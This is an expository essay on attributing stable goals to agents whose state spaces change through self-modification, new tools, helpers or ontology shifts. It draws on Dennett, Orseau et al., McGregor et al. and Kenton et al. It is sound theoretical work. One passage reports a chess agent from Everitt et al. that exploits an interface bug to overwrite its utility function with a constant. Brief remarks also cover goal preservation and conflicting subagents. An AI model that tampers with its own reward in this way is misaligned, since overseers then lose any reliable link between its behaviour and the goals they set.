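# Attributing Stable Goals to Agents Whose State Space Changes

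## Goals, state spaces and the ways a space can change

People often explain what a system does by giving it a goal. They say that a mouse went right because it wanted the cheese, or that a chess program sacrificed a bishop because it was playing to win. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have expressed such explanations mathematically, nearly always by first listing the states the system can be in, the actions it can take, or the outcomes that can follow. They then define the goal as a score or ranking over the items on that list.

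A system can outgrow the list of states used to describe it. For example, an animal may learn to use a tool, or a program may edit its own code or start a second program and hand over half the work. The old list may then leave out much of what the system can do, and a score defined over that list gives no value to anything left out. Whether the system still has "the same goal" is partly a question of fact and partly one of what the phrase can mean.

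The goals at issue are mostly attributed goals, which an observer ascribes to a system to explain or predict its behaviour. An instructed goal is one that somebody gives the system explicitly, for instance in a language model's prompt, and the system may or may not pursue it.

### A mouse in a corridor

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example. A mouse starts in the middle square of a three-square corridor and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it is worth 0. The mouse's chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left, so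 a mouse that wants cheese chooses right.

The *state space* is the set of all states that a model allows. Pessoa (2024), in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, calls it the "universe of the admissible". A state of the corridor specifies the mouse's square and the cheese's square, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 states. Once a modeller has fixed such a space, its dimensions do not change, and whatever the system does later is a path through states already in the space.

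The *interface* is the inputs the mouse can receive and the actions it can take (left and right). The mouse's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that gives its action for each history of inputs. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, so that one can describe the mouse as maximising the expected value of that number. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) attaches the numbers to whole histories of actions and inputs. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) attaches them to states in the agent's *ontology*, meaning the kinds of things and states the agent uses to represent the world. The mouse's ontology need not match the observer's six states, and may not contain squares at all.

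To attribute a goal, an observer must first make choices that together form a *frame*. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) list four in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*: where the agent stops and its surroundings begin, which variables the model contains, what separates a meaningful goal from a trivial one, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The third is needed because any system fits some trivial goal. For example, a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". The choice of variables matters just as much. If a model leaves out a utility variable but keeps the variables that directly affect it, the method of Kenton and colleagues labels those variables as utilities instead. If the model of the corridor leaves out the cheese, the mouse appears to want a position, even though nothing in the mouse has changed.

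Accounts of when it is justified to attribute a goal to a system fall into three families. Under predictive accounts, it is justified when treating the system as pursuing the goal is a good way to predict what it does. The best known of these is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Under causal accounts, it is justified when the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Preference-based accounts derive a utility function from the system's choices when those choices are consistent enough.

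### Four ways to change the mouse

The corridor model treats the mouse like someone playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such a player, Alexei, who sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself. It also describes Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, so she can alter herself and set up other agents inside or outside her own head. Real mice and programs are in Emmy's position. When one of them changes, it helps to ask which set of states has changed: those the physical world can be in, those in the observer's model, or those in the agent's own representation.

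Suppose first that the mouse rewrites its decision rule from "go right" to "alternate". No new physical state has become possible, since its brain could always have taken that arrangement. But the six-state model can't record which rule is in force, so the observer needs to add a variable. Ordinary learning differs from self-modification in the strict sense because it doesn't replace the rule. Everitt and colleagues point out that Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps revising its estimates of how good each action is, follows one policy throughout, because a policy takes the whole history as its input. Similarly, a mouse that tries the left after three failures on the right may have been following the same rule all along.

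It also matters which part of itself the agent rewrites. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides an agent into five parts: the hypotheses it can represent, its method of updating them, the layer that decides which edits to accept, its memory, and its reward or utility interface. A mouse with a new memory and a mouse with a new source of reward have both modified themselves, but only the second appears to have changed its goal.

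If the mouse is given a straw, it can drag the cheese towards itself from the middle square. The interface then grows from two actions to three, and the observer's states grow from six to nine because the cheese can now lie in the middle. But whether the interface grows depends on where the observer draws the boundary between the mouse and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. If the boundary is the skin and the mouse's actions are muscle movements, the straw is part of the corridor and the interface does not change.

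A mouse that builds a helper adds a component to the world as the observer describes it. The corridor has six states without a helper and another 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 with one. *Existence of Solutions for Hybrid Dynamical Systems on Graph State-Space* (Doliveira, Roman and colleagues, 2026) quotes the mathematician Morris Hirsch on the same difficulty in modelling an embryo, where "the number of cells change, new tissues and organs appear". Unlike straws, helpers also make it unclear whose goal the observer is describing. The helper may be a *subagent*, directed by the mouse, or a *successor* that carries on after the mouse has stopped. A helper built to run to the right-hand square will keep running there after the cheese has moved. *Embedded Agency* gives a larger-scale example, in which an agent that wants to save the world sets up a subagent that only wants to make money, and the two come into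 conflict.

In the last case the mouse stops representing squares and starts representing smells. Its ontology has changed, but the physical states and the signals from its nose are the same, and the observer can keep the six-state model. If the mouse's goal was "be in the square with the cheese", that goal refers to something its representation no longer contains. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and tries to resolve it with a translation map, a rule that matches states in the new description with states in the old. Defining the goal over the agent's inputs alone would avoid the crisis, since these do not change, but De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about the cheese, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for it. The translation approach assumes that sensors and motors stay the same, so it does not cover a mouse that acquires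 a straw and a new ontology at the same time.

Current software agents undergo several of these changes at once. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an agent's state as a frozen language model plus everything around it that can change: prompts, tools, the code that coordinates them, and the structure of subagents. This definition covers the rewritten rule, the straw and the helper. It is harder to tell whether a new prompt also changes the ontology, because the model that forms the representations stays frozen.

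### Three questions about the goal afterwards

After any of these changes, one can ask whether the attribution is still well defined, whether the attributed goal is the same, and whether the agent tends to keep it. These questions can easily have different answers, but discussions of "stable goals" often treat them as one.

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text and tries to maximise a reward for winning. A bug in the text interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1, and it does so. The old and new utility functions are both well defined over the same histories, and they are clearly different, so the agent did not keep its original one.

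With the mouse that switches to smells, the problem arises much earlier. "Be in the square with the cheese" has no value in its new ontology until somebody supplies a translation. Suppose the observer proposes "be where the smell is strongest". Both goals lead to the same moves as long as only the cheese smells, but they can lead to different moves if someone rubs cheese on the left-hand wall. Whether they were ever the same goal depends on the range of situations in which the observer compares them, and the corridor does not determine that range. Someone has to choose it before asking whether the mouse tends to keep its goal, because "keeping" a goal presupposes a test for whether two goals are the same.

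Everitt and colleagues set out to formalise a well-known argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In 2008, Omohundro argued that an intelligent agent will want its future self to pursue its present goal, because the goal is then more likely to be achieved. This argument about keeping a goal assumes that the agent can evaluate its future self's actions by its present goal, which the mouse with the new ontology cannot yet do.

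It can also be too easy to answer "yes" to the question of definition. For any fixed policy, Everitt and colleagues construct a utility function that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action agrees with that policy. Every policy is therefore optimal for some utility function, so there will be some goal to attribute after any rewriting. The useful question is whether the kind of goal the observer was prepared to consider beforehand still applies.

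### The enlarged state space and its price

The standard solution is to start with a larger space that contains every version of the agent, so that a change of space becomes a move within a fixed space. For the mouse, each state would include its square, the cheese's square, the rule in force, any straws and any helpers.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which studies goals that accept correction by a developer, includes the physical basis of the agent's goal in the state. Two states can then differ only in the agent's goal, and a change of goal is a transition between them, like any other change in the world. Everitt and colleagues instead enlarge the set of actions, so that each action pairs a move in the world with the name of the policy to use next, such as "move left, and use rule 7 from now on". An agent that does not modify itself keeps choosing the name of its current policy.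 For systems whose parts come and go, Doliveira and colleagues build a single space from all the graphs (networks of labelled points and links) that use labels from a given set. They apply it to gut bacteria during a course of antibiotics and the treatment that restores the bacteria afterwards.

The repair works mathematically. Its first drawback is that someone must know in advance every form the agent could take. Even the policies cannot all be named. Suppose the mouse has two moves and a finite number *k* of policy names. A policy's first step is one of 2*k* pairs of move and name, so there are at least 2*k* policies, too many for *k* names. An infinite set of names does not help. The histories themselves contain names, so a policy must respond to at least as many histories as there are names, and the number of ways of responding is larger still. Everitt and colleagues conclude that some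 policies will necessarily lack names. This is a mild loss if the names are computer programs, which they suggest as a natural choice, because the only policies left out are ones that no program computes.

Listing kinds of things in advance is harder than listing names. The graphs of Doliveira and colleagues can gain and lose points, but each point carries one number, and the labels are there from the beginning. Such a space could hold a hundred helpers if a single number described each of them, but a helper with a sense of smell would need a variable that nobody had included. Pessoa objects that a modeller would need a complete list of parts to include everything that matters. A brain region that serves as one unit in one context may have to count as two in another, because some of its cells respond to dopamine and others to serotonin. Neuroscientists have found more than 3,000 types of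 neuron, and they do not know beforehand which divisions will matter.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) go furthest in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. They argue that physicists can state their space of possibilities in advance, while the space in evolution keeps changing in ways nobody can state beforehand, because no procedure could list every use an organism might make of one of its parts. The set of all arrangements of atoms is easy to define in advance but of little use, even though it contains every organism there will ever be. Longo and colleagues note that the universe could not make every protein 200 amino acids long in 10³⁹ times its own lifetime, and a list of such molecules would not identify a heart. These points don't establish their conclusion that no law entails the course of evolution, but they are enough to create a problem for attributing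 goals, which observers describe in terms of cheese and hearts and hardly ever in terms of atoms. Similarly, the set of all possible texts contains every prompt and tool a software agent will ever write for itself, but doesn't indicate which texts would give it a new ability.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) reserves "goal-directedness" for maintaining the organisation that a living system needs to survive, and uses "open-endedness" for the capacity to rebuild one's own space of future possibilities. This rebuilding includes the system's norms, so on this account the standard for judging success can change along with the space.

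The other problem remains even for someone who knows every form in advance. A goal defined on the large space may not be the goal that the observer first attributed. In the corridor, the original utility function covers the six states without a helper and assigns nothing to the 18 states with one. If utilities can only be 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to fill in the rest, and all the resulting utility functions agree with the original on the first six states. For example, one counts only cheese that the mouse itself reaches, while another counts cheese that the helper reaches. Observations from before the helper existed cannot distinguish between these functions.

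Modellers usually settle by assumption whether an agent's utility depends on self-modification. Everitt and colleagues assume that it never does, which leaves the agent free to make harmless improvements, such as speeding up its computation. They mention the alternative, a utility function that penalises any self-modification, but set it aside. An agent with that utility function has a different goal from the one they model, although the two would behave in exactly the same way until they could first rewrite themselves.

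## The intentional stance: attributing goals by predicting behaviour

An observer who sees only behaviour cannot distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) bases its account of goals on such an observer. On this account, a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as rational predicts its behaviour well.

### Dennett's test

The standard example is a chess-playing computer, whose next move a person can predict in three ways. From the physical stance, they use the machine's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they use knowledge of the program and assume that nothing breaks down. From the intentional stance, they ask what a rational player who wanted to win would do. People usually reserve the physical stance for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"), and *Intentional Systems* calls a full physical prediction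 of the chess computer "pointless and herculean".

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it means to attribute a belief to someone. A realist thinks that asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether they have a virus. The answer is a fact about what is inside them, and outsiders can make good guesses about it. An interpretationist thinks it is more like asking whether someone has style or talent. Dennett draws on both views, holding that it is an objective fact whether the strategy of treating a system as rational succeeds, but that an observer can discover this only by trying the strategy.

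In *The intentional stance*, Dennett argues that human behaviour has real patterns that show up only in a description that mentions wants and beliefs. He imagines Martians who can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead by tracking subatomic particles, without ever treating a broker as wanting anything. Dennett says they would still miss these patterns, which is his answer to the worry that if we attribute goals in order to predict behaviour, goals exist only for observers who can't do the physics.

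According to *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few errors, the sender can use a shorter description, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …". Goals are patterns of this sort in behaviour, and they are often noisy. Assuming that a chess opponent plays sensibly usually rules out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves.

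Attributing a goal to a system can greatly reduce the calculation needed to predict its behaviour. For example, the Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. Some arrangements of cells work as a general-purpose computer, so an arrangement could play chess. The design that Dennett cites would need about 10¹³ cells. Someone predicting its next move from the rule would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. If they assumed that its goal was checkmate, they could predict the move with a little thought about chess.

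The grid is also an enlarged state space that includes every possible configuration from the start. But the goal of checkmate applies to chess positions, so it can't be stated in terms of these configurations without a scheme for reading cells as pieces.

### When the best prediction changes

Debris can drift across the grid and break the chess computer. Predictions that treat it as a chess player then fail, so by Dennett's test it no longer has the goal of winning, even though the cells still follow the same rule.

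Gradual changes are harder to classify. Suppose a system acts for a while as if it wanted one thing and later as if it wanted another. An observer can describe this as one goal pursued with many errors, as two goals with a switch between them, or as a single complicated goal that covers both periods. Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data and can both get rich. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a high error rate. Brown uses a complicated pattern that predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. On this view, whether the goal changed depends on whether mentioning a switch removes enough errors to justify the longer description.

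An observer's predictions can also improve without the agent's goal changing. If Brown finds the extra regularity in May, Brown's best prediction changes then, even though the pattern was in the data all along. The goal has changed only if the best description of the behaviour itself has changed, and an observer who is still learning about the system can easily mistake an improvement in their own predictions for a change in the goal.

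### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They assume a system with clearly identified inputs and outputs. A *device* is a direct rule that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next output. An *agent* is a utility function together with the rule "take a best action for this function, except for an error with probability ε". The observer considers many devices and many agents, gives the two kinds equal prior probability, and applies Bayes' rule. If *D* is the weighted average of the probabilities that the devices gave to the observed outputs, and *G* is the same average for the agents, then

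P(agent | record) = *G* / (*D* + *G*).

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts to the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and its own last move (four), so there are 24 situations and 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) possible tables of reactions. An agent has one of four goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of *D* and *G*, so lower is better, and a difference of *d* points means odds of e^*d* to 1 in favour of the lower score.

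| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps (shortest route 36) | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Changes target on the way | 64.49 | 92.14 with one fixed goal, 30.30 if goals can switch |

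The direct route to the magenta balloon favours treating the mover as an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because trying to reach a balloon that is hard to get to explains many moves that would otherwise seem odd. A short reaction rule covers the behaviour of the triangle that turns at walls. A person might still say that it "wants to avoid walls", but that was not one of the four goals considered.

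The last row bears most directly on stable goals. The triangle heads for one balloon, turns before reaching it, and heads for the green one instead. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the odds favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to switch goals, with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. On the same path, the odds then favour the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one. In their simplified version, a switch at step 20 lowers the agent explanation's score by ln 21 + ln 4, or about 4.4 points, whereas allowing switches raised it by 61.8. A system can therefore change its goal and still count as an agent, as long as it does so rarely.

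That margin probably overstates the agent's advantage, because the devices couldn't change their tables of reactions in the same way. The agent can also switch only among goals on a fixed list. If somebody added a fifth balloon and the triangle went for it, no hypothesis would include the new goal.

The calculation also gives the Martians some mathematical support. An observer with unlimited computing power could consider every computable device, halving the prior weight for each extra bit in its program. One such program is a general planner with a utility function attached, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planner, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises computing time, which greatly weakens this result. The advantage of attributing goals then depends partly on the observer having limited computing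 power, as every real observer does.

### Attributions that fit a policy

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, replaced the comparison of predictions with a test of consistency. (POMDPs are decision problems in which the agent can't see the whole state.) They ask whether an observer can interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs updated by Bayes' rule, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs and some goal. The beliefs may be false, because the test doesn't depend on the machine's real surroundings. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, also test for consistency but use only outward behaviour.

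Their basic object is a *transducer*, which has a finite set of possible inputs and a finite set of possible outputs. It gives a probability for each output it might produce next. After producing an output and receiving an input, it becomes another transducer, which gives probabilities for the following output, and so on without end. A policy is a transducer whose inputs are sensor values from a set *S* and whose outputs are actions from a set *A*. The observer knows the whole policy, including what the system would do after inputs it has never received.

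A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that takes actions from *A* as input and outputs sensor values from *S*, along with a success signal that is on or off at each step. The system never receives this signal, and the goal attributed to it is to make the signal come on at least once.

A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no policy with the same inputs and actions has a higher probability of at least one success. The observer may then attribute the teleo-environment to the system, as an account of what the system believes about its surroundings and what it wants from them. McGregor and colleagues call this attribution permissible.

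Usually many attributions are permissible at once. If the mouse on the icy corridor gets only one move and its policy is to go right, the observer may attribute to it a belief that the cheese is on the right with any probability from 0.5 upwards. The observer could also attribute to it a belief that the cheese is on the left and that the ice reverses most moves, or a wish to avoid cheese combined with a belief that the cheese is on the left. In the classical representation theorems, which derive utilities from preferences, the alternatives differ only by fairly simple transformations, but here they can differ in kind.

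### Why the update assumes failure

After the system acts and senses something, its policy has turned into a new policy, and the observer needs a new attribution. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that one is always available if the old attribution is updated in a particular way. Write *V*(π, ε) for the probability that policy π achieves at least one success in teleo-environment ε. Splitting this by what happens on the first step gives

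*V*(π, ε) = P(success now) + Σ P(*s*, *a*, no success now) × *V*(π′, ε′),

where the sum runs over sensor values *s* and actions *a*. Here π′ is the policy after *s* and *a*, and ε′ is the teleo-environment after *a*, *s* and a success signal that stayed off. Suppose that some other policy did better than π′ in ε′. One could then build a policy that copies π until that point and switches to the better one afterwards, and it would beat π in ε. But π was optimal in ε, so no such policy exists and π′ is optimal for ε′.

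The future appears only in the second term, where success has not yet happened. The updated attribution therefore conditions on the action, the sensor value, and not having succeeded, even though the system can't observe the success signal and may have succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*. "Filtering" is the usual name for step-by-step Bayesian updating about something that changes.

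One of their examples shows why the extra condition matters. On the first step, the system either succeeds, with probability 0.9, and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y. Only action A brings success in X, only action B does in Y, and the sensors don't distinguish the two environments. Suppose the right action always works and the system gets one more try. If it takes A, the probability of at least one success is 0.9, because A fails in Y. If it takes B, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The optimal policy therefore takes B, even though the system is probably in X.

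After the first step, an observer who uses ordinary Bayesian updating believes that the system is in X with probability 0.9. Given that belief, A succeeds with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, so the policy that was optimal now looks like a mistake. If the observer also conditions on the system not having succeeded yet, this rules out X, because the system enters X only by succeeding. B is then certain to work, and the attribution is permissible again. The right update depends on the kind of goal. A system whose goal was to succeed as many times as possible would take A, which yields 1.8 successes on average, compared with 1.0 for B.

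Under the updated attribution, the system is oddly certain that it is in Y, although an onlooker with the same signals would assign X a probability of 0.9. McGregor and colleagues show that the observer can avoid this by rewriting the original teleo-environment so that the success signal can come on only once. Ordinary Bayesian updating then works. The system believes it is probably in X, but it can't succeed there again, so A brings success with probability 0 and B with probability 0.1. Both attributions predict the same behaviour, so behaviour doesn't determine whether the system has an unreasonable belief and could still succeed in X, or has a reasonable belief and X no longer contains anything it wants.

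### What permissibility leaves open

Every policy has some permissible attribution, as with the utility functions of Everitt and colleagues. In a teleo-environment where success is impossible, every policy has the same zero probability of succeeding, so every policy is optimal.

Requiring the policy to be the *only* optimal one does not help much. For any deterministic policy, McGregor and colleagues construct a teleo-environment that gives a three-quarters chance of success at every step as long as the system follows that policy, and no chance after any deviation. The policy eventually succeeds with probability 1, while every other policy has some chance of never succeeding. A policy that involves chance cannot be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of other policies. Its probability of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them is at least as likely to succeed. The policies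 that are uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment are therefore exactly the deterministic ones.

McGregor and colleagues think this challenges the idea that behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems, and cite the work of Orseau and colleagues as an example of that idea. The challenge has less force against a method that weighs goals by their simplicity. A teleo-environment made to fit one policy has to contain that policy, so its description is at least about as long as the policy's, and an observer looking for short descriptions gains nothing by using it. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework gives no way to tell which permissible attributions are better. They doubt that it will often be fruitful to explain a system by its belief that it must do exactly what it does.

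Limited memory causes a different problem. Suppose a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to leave at the second one but remembers nothing. The driver can only drive on at each exit with some fixed probability *p*, and so succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1/4 when *p* = 1/2. Flipping a coin at every exit is therefore the optimal memoryless policy, and the observer may attribute the wish to take the second exit. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the task is to leave at the next one. The coin flip now succeeds half the time, while a memoryless driver who almost always exits would almost always succeed. Because the coin flip is no longer optimal, the observer may not attribute the wish to take the next exit, although neither the driver nor the wish has changed.

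The proof fails here because a driver without memory can't switch to a better policy after a particular stretch of road. McGregor and colleagues show that randomness is not the cause by giving a second example, in which the best policy for a machine with limited memory is deterministic and updating still fails. Extra memory can also make an attribution invalid. If the driver gains the ability to count to two, driving on once and then exiting always succeeds, so a driver who continues to flip coins is no longer optimal for the old goal. An observer who saw only that the attribution no longer held might wrongly conclude that the driver had a different goal.

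### Giving the mouse a straw

McGregor and colleagues do not discuss systems that gain new inputs or actions. The analysis here applies their definitions to that case, and its conclusions are not theirs.

Within the framework, a transducer always turns into another transducer with the same inputs and outputs, so a policy cannot acquire a new action. Once the mouse has its straw and can drag the cheese, the old teleo-environment still covers only "left" and "right". It does not define a probability of success for any policy that might use the straw. A policy is optimal only relative to all its rivals, and these now include policies that drag, so even a mouse that ignores the straw cannot be judged optimal or not. The old attribution is neither permissible nor impermissible, because it has the wrong type for the mouse's new set of actions.

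One repair is to use the largest interface from the start. The mouse then always has "drag" among its actions and "holding a straw" among its possible sensor values, although dragging does nothing until the straw arrives. The theorem on value-laden filtering then covers the straw's arrival like any other event. But the update is undefined for a sensor value to which the teleo-environment gave probability zero, so before any straw appeared, the observer must have attributed to the mouse a belief that straws might turn up.

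The observer must also have decided whether cheese that the mouse drags counts as success. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the mouse would do with a straw in the enlarged interface. That knowledge can rule out some answers. An observer who has only watched the mouse in an empty corridor doesn't have it, so this repair leaves real observers uncertain about the policy instead of the goal.

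The other repair is a translation map from the new actions to the old ones. To find out what dragging leads to, the observer looks up the old action assigned to it and runs the old teleo-environment on that action. (New sensor values would need a map as well.) If "drag" translates to "right", a mouse that drags is doing as well as one that walks right, and the attribution is permissible, but if it translates to "left", the mouse is making a mistake. An observer who chooses the map after seeing the behaviour can choose whether the attribution is permissible, so the map needs an independent basis, such as the physical effects of the actions.

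Even a well-chosen map can fail to capture what makes the new action useful. Suppose that the straw pulls in whatever is in the right-hand square without slipping, so that dragging works with probability 0.9. No translation into the old actions gives that number, and the best one gives the 0.70 of walking right. The mouse would then be indifferent between walking and dragging, so the observer would have no reason to expect it to use the straw. To write in the correct 0.9, the observer has to describe an action that the old teleo-environment lacked, which amounts to making the first repair at a later stage.

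The first repair is better when the observer can list the possible tools in advance, because the theorem then connects the attributions before and after. The second doesn't require the observer to foresee the tools, but no theorem guarantees that the translated attribution will be permissible.

The mouse that switches from squares to smells presents the opposite difficulty. Its interface stays the same, so if its behaviour does too, every old attribution remains permissible and the switch makes no difference in the framework. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation, which is that their framework treats some different beliefs as one. For example, a person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the framework does not distinguish these beliefs.

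### Relative or arbitrary

Choosing an interface is part of choosing a frame, and Abel and colleagues argue that any judgement about a system's agency depends on a frame. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does in light of those goals. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on one of the four choices that make up a frame.

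An observer could draw the boundary of a learning program around its random-number generator and every layer of its neural network, or around just the last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is optimal. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own motion, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not, but a formal test of this depends on the choice of causal variables. The observer also needs some further principle, such as simplicity or maximum entropy, to rule out trivial goals, such as a reward of zero everywhere. A policy that gives different actions in different states is adaptive if every change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the observer treats the policy as a fixed table.

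Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is frame-dependent because it requires all of these conditions. They present the argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. A proof would also need the premise that some single frame satisfies all the conditions together. If no frame did so for a given stone, the stone would not be an agent in any frame, even if each condition held in some frame. The argument is most convincing for systems such as thermostats, where it is easy to find one frame that satisfies all the conditions and another that doesn't.

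Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the choice of commitments is arbitrary. Their argument shows at most that attributions are relative to a frame, as speed is. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and both statements are true. There is a rule for converting one speed into the other, and nobody has supplied such a rule for agency, but attributions would be arbitrary only if nothing favoured one frame over another. Abel and colleagues leave this open. Following Dennett, they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing.

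"Real Patterns" explains how that principle would work. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart describes something that is there. Dennett says that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns but not by betting on them. By the same test, attributing the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" to a broken thermostat predicts nothing beyond what we already know from its being stuck. "Wants cheese", together with a few facts about straws, predicts the mouse's behaviour both before and after it gets a straw. "Wants to walk right" fits the earlier record equally well but needs an extra clause to cover the later behaviour. An observer can therefore ask whether carrying the old goal across the change gives a shorter description of the whole record than starting again with a new one. This test gives "the same goal" a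 usable meaning even where the old attribution has the wrong type.

This reply rules out many frames but does not always leave only one. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown each interpret a woman called Ella. Their interpretations broadly agree and are equally reliable over the years, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat his failure to predict it as noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett accepts that both patterns could be real and that no deeper fact would decide between them. Two observers with equally good predictive records could disagree in the same way about whether an agent's goal survived a change.

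The length of a description also depends on the language the observer uses. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the record grows. But the record of what a system does with a new tool or goal starts out short, so the observer's prior choices matter most just after the change. When the triangle in the experiment of Orseau and colleagues turned away from its first balloon, the calculation could not identify the new target until the triangle had entered the middle corridor.

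## Causal definitions: testing what a system responds to

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. The goal "stop the water" predicts its behaviour perfectly, yet the rock would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues use this contrast to propose a definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

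To apply this definition, an observer has to change the system's surroundings and see how it responds, because watching alone shows only what the system does in the circumstances that actually arise. This takes more work, but the test can handle very simple systems. The method of Orseau and colleagues favours a goal that compresses the behaviour, and a single choice between left and right is too short for any goal to compress. The causal test can handle this case because the system may choose differently if the effects of its choice change.

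### Intervening on the mouse

Kenton and colleagues describe the mouse in the icy corridor with three *object-level variables*: its choice *D*, its final position *X*, and whether it gets the cheese, *U*. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of *D* is the mouse's policy, the mechanism of *X* is the probability *p* = 0.75 that the mouse ends up where it chose to go, and the mechanism of *U* is the probability *q* = 0.9 that the cheese is on the right. A model with both kinds of variable is a *mechanised causal model*.

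An experimenter can intervene on either kind. Carrying the mouse into the left-hand square in one trial changes *X*, but the mouse has already chosen, so its policy can't respond. Putting the cheese mostly on the left for many trials changes the mechanism of *U*, which the mouse can learn about. Once the mouse has stopped learning, the experimenter measures its new policy by watching further trials.

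Going right gives the mouse a better chance of cheese than going left by

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1),

which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the original values. If *q* falls to 0.1, the difference becomes −0.4, and a mouse that knows this goes left. It also goes left if *p* falls to 0.25, so that the ice reverses most moves. If both fall, it goes right again.

The procedure starts by looking for causal arrows. For each pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. In the corridor, the policy responds to both *p* and *q*. These arrows don't yet show whether the mouse wants cheese or wants to be in a particular square, so the experimenter cuts some of the links and tries again. An arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is a *terminal edge* if it passes two tests:

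- The mechanism of *V* still responds after the experimenter has removed every effect of *W* on other variables.
- The mechanism of *V* stops responding after the experimenter has removed every effect of *V* on other variables.

The arrow from *q* to the policy passes both tests. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to remove for the first test. For the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's final position independent of its choice, so the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. The arrow from *p* fails the first test, because if the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it has no reason to respond to how slippery the floor is.

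The algorithm then labels the object-level variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. The rest are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the corridor, the choice is a decision, the position is a chance variable and the cheese is a utility. An observer who had only seen the mouse go right could not have ruled out that it wanted to be in the right-hand square.

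### When the labels are correct

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct labels under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and the utilities they affect belongs to exactly one agent.
- Every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes.
- An agent chooses among equally good policies by a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
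- Terminal edges lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, and agents can respond to the change.

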